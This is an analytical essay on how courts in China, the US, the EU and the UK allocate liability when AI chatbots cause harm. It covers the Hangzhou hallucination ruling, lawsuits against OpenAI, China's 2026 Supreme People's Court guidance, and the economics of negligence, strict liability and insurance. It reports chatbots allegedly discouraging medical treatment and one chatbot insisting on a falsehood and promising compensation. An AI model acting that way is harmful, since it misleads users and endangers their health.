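# Courts as promoters of innovation, and what that means for liability when AI causes harm

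## How courts decide who pays for harm from new technology

Liability law decides who pays when one person's activity injures another. When a new technology causes its first injuries, legislatures often haven't written a rule for them, so judges have to apply one made for something else. Broader liability compensates more victims but raises costs for a young industry. Some judges openly limit liability to help the industry grow, and others may do so without saying it. Courts in China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ in this respect, which affects what would follow serious AI harm, meaning death, grave injury or very large loss caused by an AI system, including harm to many people at once.

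Suppose a man with a swollen calf becomes short of breath and asks a chatbot whether he needs to go to a hospital. It advises him to rest at home, but a blood clot has reached his lungs. He survives with permanent heart damage.

This patient is invented, but people have already sued over similar events. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a clot in his lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, also sued OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine.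 No court has tested that allegation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), American suits over health-related AI were mostly at an early stage in August 2026 and had produced no findings on the merits, so any account of how the patient's case would end is a prediction.

### The steps of a claim

In American and British law, the patient must first show that the developer owed him a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A company whose product or service can physically injure its users will often struggle to deny that it owes them this duty. Strangers have a harder time establishing one. When a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI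 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. If the patient had fainted at the wheel and hit a cyclist, the cyclist could expect much the same reply. Chinese courts tend to treat duty as part of fault. Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes a Guangzhou judgment in which the court found an AI service provider at fault because it had not taken reasonable care, and held that it owed compensation for infringing content its system had generated.

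What the patient must prove next depends on the liability rule. Under fault liability, which common-law lawyers call negligence, he must show that the developer was careless. In *AI Enters the Exam Room*, written for lawyers who defend such companies, Lanphear (2026) expects plaintiffs to argue that developers already detect harmful content and cut off conversations to protect copyrighted material, and could do the same to protect a user in danger. Plaintiffs will also cite a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested an AI health tool on simulated emergencies and found that it sometimes recommended routine care for conditions the researchers classed as emergencies.

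The level of care the developer owed is open to argument. A judge could compare the developer with other software companies or with a competent doctor, and a doctor who sent this patient home would probably be found negligent. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* discusses a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service and points out that ChatGPT passed the bar exam.

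The burden of proof also matters, because the records that would reveal carelessness are on the developer's servers. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese law has a middle category for such problems, presumed-fault liability, which requires the defendant to show that it was not at fault. Chinese courts can use it only where a statute provides for it.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The most important form here is product liability, a set of often strict rules that make a maker pay for harm caused by a defective product. The maker does not have to pay everyone its product hurts. Open Casebook gives the example of a car that works exactly as it should but still runs into a shop. The patient would have to show a defect in the product's manufacture, its design, or its warnings and instructions.

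Most of the argument over a chatbot would concern design and warnings. Lanphear describes two tests that American courts use for design. Under one, a design is defective if the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The risk-utility test is close to judging whether a sensible company would have chosen the design, so "strict" liability for a bad design is less strict than it sounds, at least in the many American courts that use this test. On warnings, the developer will point to its notice that the chatbot does not diagnose. The patient will answer that a tool that accepts medical records and comments on symptoms encourages people to use it for diagnosis despite the notice.

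Many claims fail under either rule because the claimant cannot prove causation. The patient must show that better advice would have sent him to hospital in time for treatment to help. Lanphear thinks this may be the developer's strongest defence, because the developer can point to the patient's existing illness, the other websites he read, how he phrased his question and his failure to see a doctor. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) likewise expects negligence claims against chatbot makers to depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

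The patient must also have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. Heart damage qualifies everywhere. If the chatbot had instead given him the wrong deadline for an insurance claim, he would have suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate that. The defendant must also be able to pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to cover what a court could award.

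Even if a patient proves all this, the developer may raise a defence. It may rely on its terms of use, though British law bars a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and the EU's product rules also bar contractual waivers. It may argue that the patient misused the chatbot. In Europe, a producer can often raise the development-risk defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because its makers do not fully understand why it fails.

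Internet legislation provides two further protections, immunities and safe harbours. An immunity blocks a claim altogether, however careless the defendant was. The best-known American example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from liability for what third parties post. Lanphear doubts that it will help much here, because the model itself writes the advice. A safe harbour is weaker and protects a service from having to pay only if it meets set conditions, usually prompt removal after notice. Hogan Lovells describes an AI image platform that claimed a safe harbour in the Hangzhou Internet Court, arguing that its users had uploaded the models and the training material. The court still found it liable for contributory copyright infringement. A safe harbour also fits the patient's case badly, because nobody notified the developer before he followed the advice,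 and removing the answer afterwards would not undo the harm to his heart.

### Product or service

The patient can realistically hope for strict liability only if the chatbot counts as a product. If it counts as a service, he must prove carelessness. American judges most often consult the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", or something distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way (Bexis, 2023). Services are not products, and courts refuse strict liability when the complaint is about information rather than the physical object that carries it.

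Software doesn't fit neatly into either category. The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons why many American courts did not treat it as a product. Its failures resembled failures of human service, and strict liability for harmful ideas would raise free-speech problems. Reutiman argues that the older reliance on tangibility has distorted the definition of a product and cannot deal with things like GPS devices, which are dangerous because of the information they give.

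Courts have since loosened the rule in different ways. In litigation over social media addiction in 2023, a federal court in California considered each feature separately, asking, for example, whether parental controls had a physical counterpart. In 2024, a federal court in Florida treated a whole dating app as a product because its maker had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it. Another Florida judge ruled on a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claim arose from defects such as missing age checks, and dismissed the parts based on what the chatbot had expressed.

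In the patient's case, under that split, a complaint that the app had no step to send people with dangerous symptoms to an emergency line looks like a complaint about design, while a complaint about the sentence telling him to rest looks like one about content. But a language model's sentences result from how its makers trained it, so it is doubtful that judges can keep separating design from content for long.

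The European case closest to the patient's is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended a horseradish poultice for rheumatism and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium, so the newspaper was not defective under the EU's product rules. The reader could still sue under other rules, such as those on fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software and AI as products, so a chatbot would count as a product, unlike the newspaper's advice.

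### Who makes the law, and whom a ruling binds

China's national legislature enacts its statutes, including the Civil Code, which contains the general rules on liability. No statute deals specifically with AI, though ministries have issued measures on generative AI. A judgment binds the parties but does not become law for later cases. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, steers lower courts mainly through general guidance. Its formal judicial interpretations bind them. Its judicial policy documents create no new law but tell courts how to apply existing law, and Zhao credits them with significant practical authority. Courts also publish typical cases, which are non-binding rulings offered as models. The three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, are specialised trial courts for online disputes, and higher courts can overturn their rulings. An internet court's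 influence on later cases therefore depends on whether other courts follow its example or the SPC promotes its ruling.

American liability law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, and it varies between states, according to RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. State legislatures can replace it, and Congress can override the states. A state's highest court binds the courts below it on that state's law. A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, so other courts need not follow *Garcia* in calling a chatbot a product. Federal judges hear many of these disputes but apply state law, sometimes with little guidance. For example, New Jersey's product liability statute does not define "product", and the American Law Institute reports that a federal trial court used the Restatement's definition instead. Mark Geistfeld, quoted in The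 ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, said there was not enough case law on AI to restate in 2024. The institute's AI project is to draft principles instead.

The EU legislates on product liability through directives, which member states write into national law. Ordinary fault liability remains largely national. A national judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which interprets the rule and sends the case back. Its answer binds the referring court and other national courts that face a similar issue. A ruling like *Krone* therefore has a wider reach than any American trial court's ruling, but only on the EU rule in question. The national judge still decides whether a company was careless.

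In the United Kingdom, Parliament can change any rule, and judges develop negligence law through precedent. Supreme Court decisions bind lower courts, and in England and Wales the Court of Appeal binds the trial courts beneath it. Trial judgments are persuasive but not binding for other judges of the same rank. Strict product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to carry out the EU directive later interpreted in *Krone*. Because that ruling came after Brexit took full effect, British judges may consider it but need not follow it. English barristers still study the case, as in *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), an analysis by the chambers 2TG.

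### Where a court can favour an industry

Within the limits set by legislation, a judge who wanted to spare AI developers from liability could usually do so through the ordinary steps of deciding a claim, without inventing an immunity.

| Decision | Choice that helps the developer | Choice that helps the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Fault liability | Strict liability |
| Classification | The chatbot is a service, or its answer is mere information | The chatbot is a product |
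| Standard of care | What other AI companies do | What a competent doctor would do |
| Burden of proof | The patient proves carelessness | The developer proves that it took care |
| Type of loss | Injury and property damage only | Financial loss as well |

A court uses innovation reasoning when it treats an industry's growth as a reason for its decision. The reasoning is explicit when the judges write it down. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued guidance that made fault liability the general rule for AI and explained, in Zhao's account, that excessive liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. The Hangzhou Internet Court had already given a similar reason in a ruling on a chatbot's false answer, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Even an explicit reason may have had little effect on the decision. For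 example, a judge can add a sentence about innovation when rejecting a claim that would have failed anyway because the claimant proved no loss.

When a court considers innovation without saying so, observers can only infer it from the rule the court chose. One sign is that the court's stated reasons do not support the result. Another is that the court treats a new technology differently from an older service. If a telephone advice line would have had to pay the patient but a chatbot company does not, on the same facts and in the same courts, the newness of the industry is a plausible explanation. Patterns across many cases are better evidence than any one judgment, but cases differ in ways that are hard to control for.

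Rulings that favor AI developers can easily be mistaken for attempts to promote innovation. *Krone* held that health advice is a service outside strict liability, the result an AI developer would most like, but the defendant was a newspaper publisher and the judges based their decision on the scope of the Product Liability Directive. American courts shielded information from strict liability because it is intangible and to protect free speech, long before anyone sued over a chatbot.

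Fault liability is the ordinary default in common-law countries and in the Chinese Civil Code, so a court that applies negligence to a chatbot may simply be declining to make an exception. Treating that as a favour to the industry is the most common misreading. An article collected by The ALI Adviser defends negligence as the main basis for governing the developers of large AI models, calling it "the common law's broadest and most flexible cause of action". It would be stronger evidence of favouring the industry if a court lowered the standard of care because the company was new, or refused to apply strict liability to software that does the job of a device already covered by it.

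Judges have also expanded liability when a technology was new. According to Lawfare, American courts let most injured buyers sue only the seller until *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, allowed them to sue the manufacturer for negligence.

A company's arguments are poor evidence of what persuaded the judge. The defendants in *Garcia* warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to Value the Markets' *judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, but the judge let much of the case go forward. Jury verdicts are even harder to interpret because jurors do not publish their reasons. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram, but the verdict does not show whether jurors gave any weight to the industry's growth.

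## The economic case for and against sparing a young industry

A defendant who warns a judge that liability will chill innovation is making an economic claim. Companies decide what to build by comparing their own revenue with their own costs, so they have no reason to count the benefits a new product can bring to people who never pay for it, such as rivals who copy it and researchers who build on it. A company may therefore abandon a product that would have done more good than harm, and a large bill for injuries makes that more likely.

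Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, discusses Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat's formula for how much to reduce damages when a company doesn't capture the full benefit of its activity: m − qd = b − ph. Here m is what the company earns from one more unit of activity, q is the chance that it pays damages, d is the amount of damages, b is the benefit to other people, p is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. If the company captures the whole benefit, m equals b, and expected damages should equal expected harm. If it captures less, expected damages should fall short of expected harm by the benefit it fails to capture, so qd = ph − (b − m).

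Hylton thinks courts already do something like this. They mostly apply negligence where an activity's outside benefits roughly balance its outside harms, and strict liability where the harms far outweigh the benefits. But Hylton defines outside benefits narrowly. Cooter and Porat thought the law should go easier on some doctors because doctors do their patients so much good. Hylton replied that patients know this when they pay, and that there was no evidence that the market for medicine fails to reflect it. The same reply works against a chatbot company that points to its satisfied users. The company would have to show benefits to people who aren't its customers.

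Mistakes by judges and juries strengthen the case for relief from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that these mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or innovating. Courts probably err most while a technology is new, because nobody has settled what a careful company does. However, Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose regulation rather than judicial leniency. The state would find out in advance how risky companies are and set safety standards, and compliance would reduce penalties or, in some situations, block claims altogether.

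The R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, makes a more practical case in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*. It argues that an AI model passes through so many companies before reaching a user that none of them can predict whom a court will blame, and it expects that only large incumbents will be able to afford the lawyers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), though, cites scholars who expect natural monopolies in this industry whatever the liability rule. R Street also says that driverless cars are roughly ten times safer than human drivers, so lawsuits that delay them would lead to more deaths. But it accepts liability when defective systems cause tangible injuries, which makes its argument much less useful to a company whose system has killed someone.

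Strict liability may also raise costs for the people it protects. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance. If the company's insurer covers the same injury, the public pays for both policies, partly through higher product prices. On this account, strict liability is worthwhile only if it prevents enough injuries to justify the extra insurance cost.

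### One precaution under two rules

Suppose an AI company's system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident, an expected loss of $100 million a year. A precaution costing $40 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $25 million. The company ought to buy the precaution because it prevents $75 million of expected loss a year for $40 million.

Whether it does depends on the liability rule and the company's assets. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year and hold if the company cares only about its expected costs and courts make no mistakes.

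| Company and rule | Cost without precaution | Cost with precaution | Buys it? | Expected loss left on victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, strict liability | 100 | 40 + 25 = 65 | Yes | 0 |
| Solvent, fault liability | 100 | 40 | Yes | 25 |
| $1 billion in assets, strict liability | 20 | 40 + 5 = 45 | No | 80 |
| $1 billion in assets, fault liability | 20 | 40 | No | 80 |
| Solvent, fault liability, care defined by custom | 0 | 40 | No | 100 |

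Under strict liability, the solvent company pays for every accident, so it spends $40 million on the precaution to save $75 million. For fault liability, the table uses the Hand formula, which comes from an opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the chance of an accident and L is the loss. Here 40 is less than 75, so a company that skips the precaution pays for its accidents. A company that takes it owes nothing, even if an accident happens. The company therefore takes the precaution under both rules, but under fault liability victims bear the remaining $25 million a year of expected loss.

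The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, argues that this remainder matters, even though no sensible precaution would remove it, because it allows companies to run services that aren't worth running. Suppose a service earns $50 million a year before the costs of precaution and accidents. Under fault liability, the company spends $40 million on precaution and keeps $10 million, although accidents cost other people $25 million. Under strict liability, it would bear the full $65 million and close the service. But if the service also brings $20 million a year to people who pay nothing for it, the total benefit is $70 million and closing it is a mistake. Whether relief is a good idea here depends on the size of this outside benefit, which a judge has no good way to measure.

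### The case against relief

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives and worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil accepts that AI may have outside benefits but would pay for them with grants, tax credits and prizes, which governments can direct to the projects that produce them. Relief from liability is a badly aimed subsidy. In the example, fault liability is worth $25 million a year to the company because that is the remaining expected harm, and a safer company with the same outside benefits would get less. Judges can't award grants, so this argument should persuade legislators more than courts.

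Weil also thinks court error is a reason to prefer strict liability. In the example, a court that wrongly believed the precaution cut the chance of an accident only to 1.3% would value it at $35 million and excuse the company for skipping it. Under strict liability, nobody has to make that estimate. Fault liability also requires only well-established precautions, so it gives companies little reason to look for better ones. This argument probably matters most for AI, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. *Torts v Technology Accommodating Disruptive Innovation* (2016) argues that American tort law already spares companies potentially ruinous liability for hidden, unknowable risks. If so, the industry needs no special relief, but it has a weak incentive to find those risks.

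In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil keeps negligence rather than strict liability for harm to customers, because they choose to deal with the company and can take some care themselves. For strangers, Weil proposes sharing the loss according to how far each side's conduct contributed to it. The patient with the blood clot would then have to prove carelessness, while a cyclist he hit might recover part of the loss without proving it.

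Shifting liability may have less effect than either side expects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that charges other firms by the token for access to its AI. In one case, the provider becomes liable for accidents and raises its fees, and safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. Under those conditions, a court that shifted liability to the provider would neither hold back the industry nor make it safer.

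Fault liability works in the example only because the court compares the cost of the precaution with the harm it would prevent. Courts often ask instead what other companies in the industry do. If no AI company uses the precaution, one that skips it has met the standard and owes nothing. The solvent company then saves $40 million a year by leaving it out, and victims bear the full $100 million. This can happen without anyone mentioning innovation. Relying on custom doesn't particularly help innovators either. According to *Torts and Innovation*, it taxes them and subsidises companies that replicate conventional technology. A company that invented a better safeguard would pay for it and get no legal credit.

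### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why liability has a limited effect on a company with too few assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose. The company with $1 billion therefore treats a $5 billion accident like a $1 billion one. The precaution costs $40 million but lowers the company's expected bill by only $15 million under strict liability and $20 million under fault liability, so the company won't take it under either rule.

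Shavell also found that as a company's assets shrink, fault liability remains a better deterrent than strict liability. Taking care frees a company from liability under a fault rule, but only makes a payout less likely under strict liability. In the example, any company with more than $2 billion will buy the precaution under fault liability, while under strict liability it needs about $2.7 billion. Between those figures, the seemingly gentler fault rule produces more care, so strict liability does not always deter more, though the range is narrow.

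Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, that smaller start-ups such as Mistral probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise more money from investors. Those conclusions rest on mid-2025 finances. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown a great deal since, but a court judgment of that size would come just when investors had most reason to leave.

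### Ways to restore the incentive

A company that can't pay for an accident has little reason to insure against it. With the precaution, full cover at a fair price would cost the $1 billion company $25 million a year, and the precaution itself would cost another $40 million. Going without both costs it $20 million. Shavell therefore considered compulsory insurance. An insurer that can see whether the company has taken the precaution will charge $25 million with it and $100 million without it, so the company takes it. An insurer that can't see charges the same either way, so the company skips the precaution and saves $40 million. This can be worse than no insurance, because the company's own assets are no longer at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise found that compulsory cover tends to help when insurers can observe care and to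 weaken the incentive to take care when they can't.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can observe enough about AI companies' safety practices. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details and based most premiums on revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often got no discount. Insurers may also not want to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI's coverage reportedly stops at about $300 million, or 6% of the damage in the example.

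Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophes that injure people other than customers. A specialised insurer, ideally one that the major developers own together, would inspect them closely because its own money would be at stake. Trout expects this to need a legal mandate. For now the record of cyber insurance is better evidence, because it comes from a market that has operated. A mandate would, however, remove one cause of that market's failure, which was insurers' fear of losing clients to less demanding competitors.

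Some disasters are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil would make companies pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into joining, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that loss among the victims would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter.

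American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are wary of awards that are a high multiple of compensation, which here is 200. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislators could remove them. The $2 billion award is also too low unless every deployment this risky ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion for the company to pay $2 billion per deployment on average. A company with $1 billion couldn't pay either award, so punitive damages would need to be backed by compulsory insurance. Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if small accidents rarely precede large ones.

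A regulator could instead order the company to buy the precaution, which would work even on a company with no assets. Shavell objects that the regulator has to know what to order, and that a company that obeys still doesn't pay for the remaining $25 million of expected loss. Weil adds that regulators must estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen at least one failure. *Efficient Regulation* answers that the case against regulation relies on courts working well, and is weaker when litigation is expensive and unpredictable. A cruder option is to require a minimum level of assets. A $5 billion minimum would guarantee full payment, but would also shut out the $1 billion company even if it could afford the precaution and the $25 million a year of expected loss.

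### What to look for in later cases

The evidence on how much liability slows innovation in practice comes from the history of earlier industries. The arguments above also lead to predictions about court records. A judge might spare an AI company in a small early case, perhaps over a wrong answer that cost a user some money, and years later an AI system might cause a disaster.

If the early ruling works as precedent, judges in death and injury cases will cite it and adopt its reasons, especially where it binds them. Its classification of AI could influence more cases than its reasons do, because a label such as "service" does not depend on the size of the harm. Judges would then refuse strict liability for an AI answer that caused a death without asking whether the reasons for the label still apply. If the early ruling defined reasonable care by industry custom, later defendants would win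 by showing that their rivals took no more care than they did. Companies would have less reason to add precautions their rivals lack, so the customary level of care would stay low.

Lost evidence would be harder to detect. When judges dismiss claims early, claimants never obtain the company's records, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law does not require companies to report many AI incidents. Later claims would fail for lack of proof, more often in places without a duty to report. In all of these cases, only companies with enough assets to fear a judgment would probably change their behaviour. Relief from liability would not make the $1 billion company less careful, but it would deprive victims of the $1 billion it could have paid.

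The early ruling may also have no effect, because judges can confine it to its facts. The clearest sign of this would be a later court distinguishing the ruling because someone died. The Hand formula gives judges a principled reason to do so, since it requires more care as the danger rises. If the accident in the example cost $50 million instead of $5 billion, the same precaution would prevent only $750,000 of expected loss a year, and skipping it would be reasonable. A court could therefore excuse the company in that case and hold it liable in the $5 billion case without contradicting itself.

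Legislators could also override the early ruling, making liability either stricter or more lenient. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reports that a California bill to shield developers from liability if they met a private body's safety standards failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in which certification will help companies in court but not fully shield them. Weil objects that a shield gives developers a reason to do only what is needed to earn it. A statute like the failed California bill could weaken later claims more than any trial judge's ruling, because every court in the state would have to apply it.

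## How Chinese courts state industry policy in judgments and official documents

China has had an early case of the kind just described, over a wrong answer and a small sum. On 29 December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court announced that a chatbot's developer owed nothing to a user who had received false information about a university. Engineers call this kind of error a hallucination, meaning that the model generates a false statement as fluently as a true one. The court included its concern for the AI industry in its reasons.

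### The wrong campus

According to *China's First Infringement Suit over Generative AI "Hallucination"* (Song and Wu, 2026), the user, a man surnamed Liang, signed up for the chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university and got wrong information about a campus. He corrected it, but the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if this proved false. When Liang gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

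The court held that the promise bound nobody. An AI system has no legal personality in China and cannot make commitments. The developer had not set up the chatbot to make offers on its behalf and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

He was left with a claim for wrongful harm, and here the court had to choose a liability rule. It gave four reasons for requiring proof of fault instead of applying strict product liability:

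- A chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality test, so it is a service and not a product.
- Information does not usually carry the high degree of danger for which the Civil Code imposes strict liability.
- The developer cannot adequately foresee or control what the model generates.
- Strict liability might burden developers too heavily and restrict the growth of the AI industry.

The point about growth is an explicit argument based on innovation. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, made it more strongly in a comment published with the report, warning that strict liability at an early stage could have a "chilling effect" and slow or even block new technology.

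The remaining reasons may influence later claims more, because they concern what a chatbot is and a judge can repeat them whatever the harm. Some would be hard to defend in a fatal case. The court said only that information is usually not highly dangerous, so the parents of a woman who died after following a chatbot's schedule for stopping her medicine could argue that theirs is the exception. The court's remark about quality tests suits a general-purpose chatbot, but a medical triage tool has one purpose, and researchers have tested such a tool on simulated emergencies. Developers also have some control, because they decide whether to release a model even if they cannot predict its answers.

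### What the developer owed its users

The court treated the duty of care as adjustable because the technology is changing quickly and people use it for almost everything. It divided the duty into three parts. Developers must strictly screen out content the law prohibits and conspicuously tell users that answers may be wrong. They must also use the industry's common technical measures to make answers more accurate, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers.

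The developer in Liang's case had placed notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation. The court found the developer not at fault.

The accuracy duty amounts to a standard of industry custom. The court required reliability at the average level of the market, according to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (Song and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. A developer judged this way could skip the $40 million precaution as long as its rivals skipped it too.

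But the court asked for more where life or mental health is at stake, requiring services that extend into healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship to meet higher technical requirements and take on special obligations to protect users. When a user asks a professional question that bears on personal or property safety, the developer must also give a direct warning at a suitable moment.

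The patient with the blood clot could make good use of this, because he asked about shortness of breath and a general notice on the welcome page is not a direct warning when he needed one. It is less clear whether he could also invoke the higher technical requirements. They apply to services that extend into specialised fields, and a developer would reply that a general chatbot does not become a medical service each time someone types in a symptom. Song and Wang do not settle what extra safeguards a developer would owe if a hallucination contributed to a death.

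### Whether the policy reason decided anything

Liang said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply, and that he had spent money checking it and suing. He gave the court no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the information had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply, so he had not shown causation either.

Strict liability would not have helped the plaintiff, because he needed to prove loss and causation under either rule. The court could have dismissed the claim because he had not proved loss, without choosing between the rules or mentioning the industry. So the ruling is poor evidence that concern for AI companies changes who wins.

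It is better evidence of what the court wants later judges to do. If Liang had proved that he missed a deadline because of the chatbot, the choice of liability rule could have decided the case, since the developer had taken the care the court required. Neither side appealed, so no higher court examined the reasoning. But Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment Song and Wu print, expects the judgment to be a very valuable reference in similar cases. Cheng lists the state's policy of promoting AI among the court's reasons and approves of the result.

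One step in the court's reasoning would help an injured claimant. Liang complained of pure economic loss, which the court said does not by itself make a developer's conduct unlawful, so he had to show that the developer had breached a duty. The court said that infringing an absolute right, such as a right over one's person or property, can be enough to show unlawfulness. Someone with heart damage would therefore start from a stronger position than Liang, but would still have to prove fault.

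### The Supreme People's Court turns the concern into guidance

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued its Opinions on adjudicating AI disputes, which have 24 articles. Article 2 sets out three principles: putting people first, supporting innovation and guarding safety (Supreme People's Court, 2026, *Supreme People's Court Issues the Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*). On innovation, the SPC tells judges to balance rights against industrial development with an "inclusive and prudent" attitude, to create an environment that tolerates failure, and to help the AI industry grow. On safety, it tells them to determine liability according to the damage an application may do and the nature and size of the risk.

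So a reason that one trial court gave on its own initiative now appears in national guidance, though it's less clear how much that changes. Article 3 makes fault liability the default unless a statute clearly provides for strict liability or presumed fault. The Civil Code already required this, so the concern for a young industry that Zhao reports was a policy reason for a rule judges had to apply anyway. The SPC's real choice was how broadly to interpret the existing strict liability rules, above all those on products.

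Article 3 also lists factors for judges to consider when deciding whether someone was careless. They include the setting in which people use the system, its autonomy and transparency, the potential risk, and how far the effects could spread. Judges must also consider what the developer did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage. This is close to the Hand formula without the cost of precautions, so a developer whose system could injure thousands should have to do more than Liang's did.

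In *Using Justice to Fasten AI's Seat Belt*, Fang (2026) praises the Opinions but says the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. That seems right, because the SPC did not rank its considerations. Two judges could disagree about whether the same chatbot's autonomy or its warnings matter more, and so reach opposite results.

### The notice rule

The SPC borrowed the safe harbour of internet law for generative AI. Under article 7, a person whose reputation or privacy is harmed by generated content can notify the provider, with preliminary evidence and real identity details. A provider that does not then promptly stop generating the content is liable for the harm. If another user used malicious prompts to produce the content, that user is liable too.

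At the press conference, Zhou Jiahai, who directs the SPC's research office, justified the rule by saying that a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt, according to Cheng (2026) in *The Top Court Draws Red Lines for AI and Marks Out Certainty for Innovation*. A provider cannot foresee every prompt or review every answer, but it can act once somebody complains. Si Yanli, Zhou's deputy, gave the same justification. Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, reports that the SPC presented the rule as a balance between protecting rights and developing the industry.

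Making liability depend on notice makes sense for a false story about someone's criminal record, which the model might otherwise generate again. It makes little sense for bad medical advice, because the injury comes before any complaint. Article 7 covers reputation, privacy and other personality rights, and article 990 of the Civil Code includes life, body and health among those rights. Read literally, this might let a developer argue that it is not liable for a fatal answer until someone has reported it. The better reading is against the developer. Article 7 makes a provider liable if it ignores a notice, but that does not excuse every provider that received no notice. The SPC's comparison was also with online infringement, where removing the content limits the damage.

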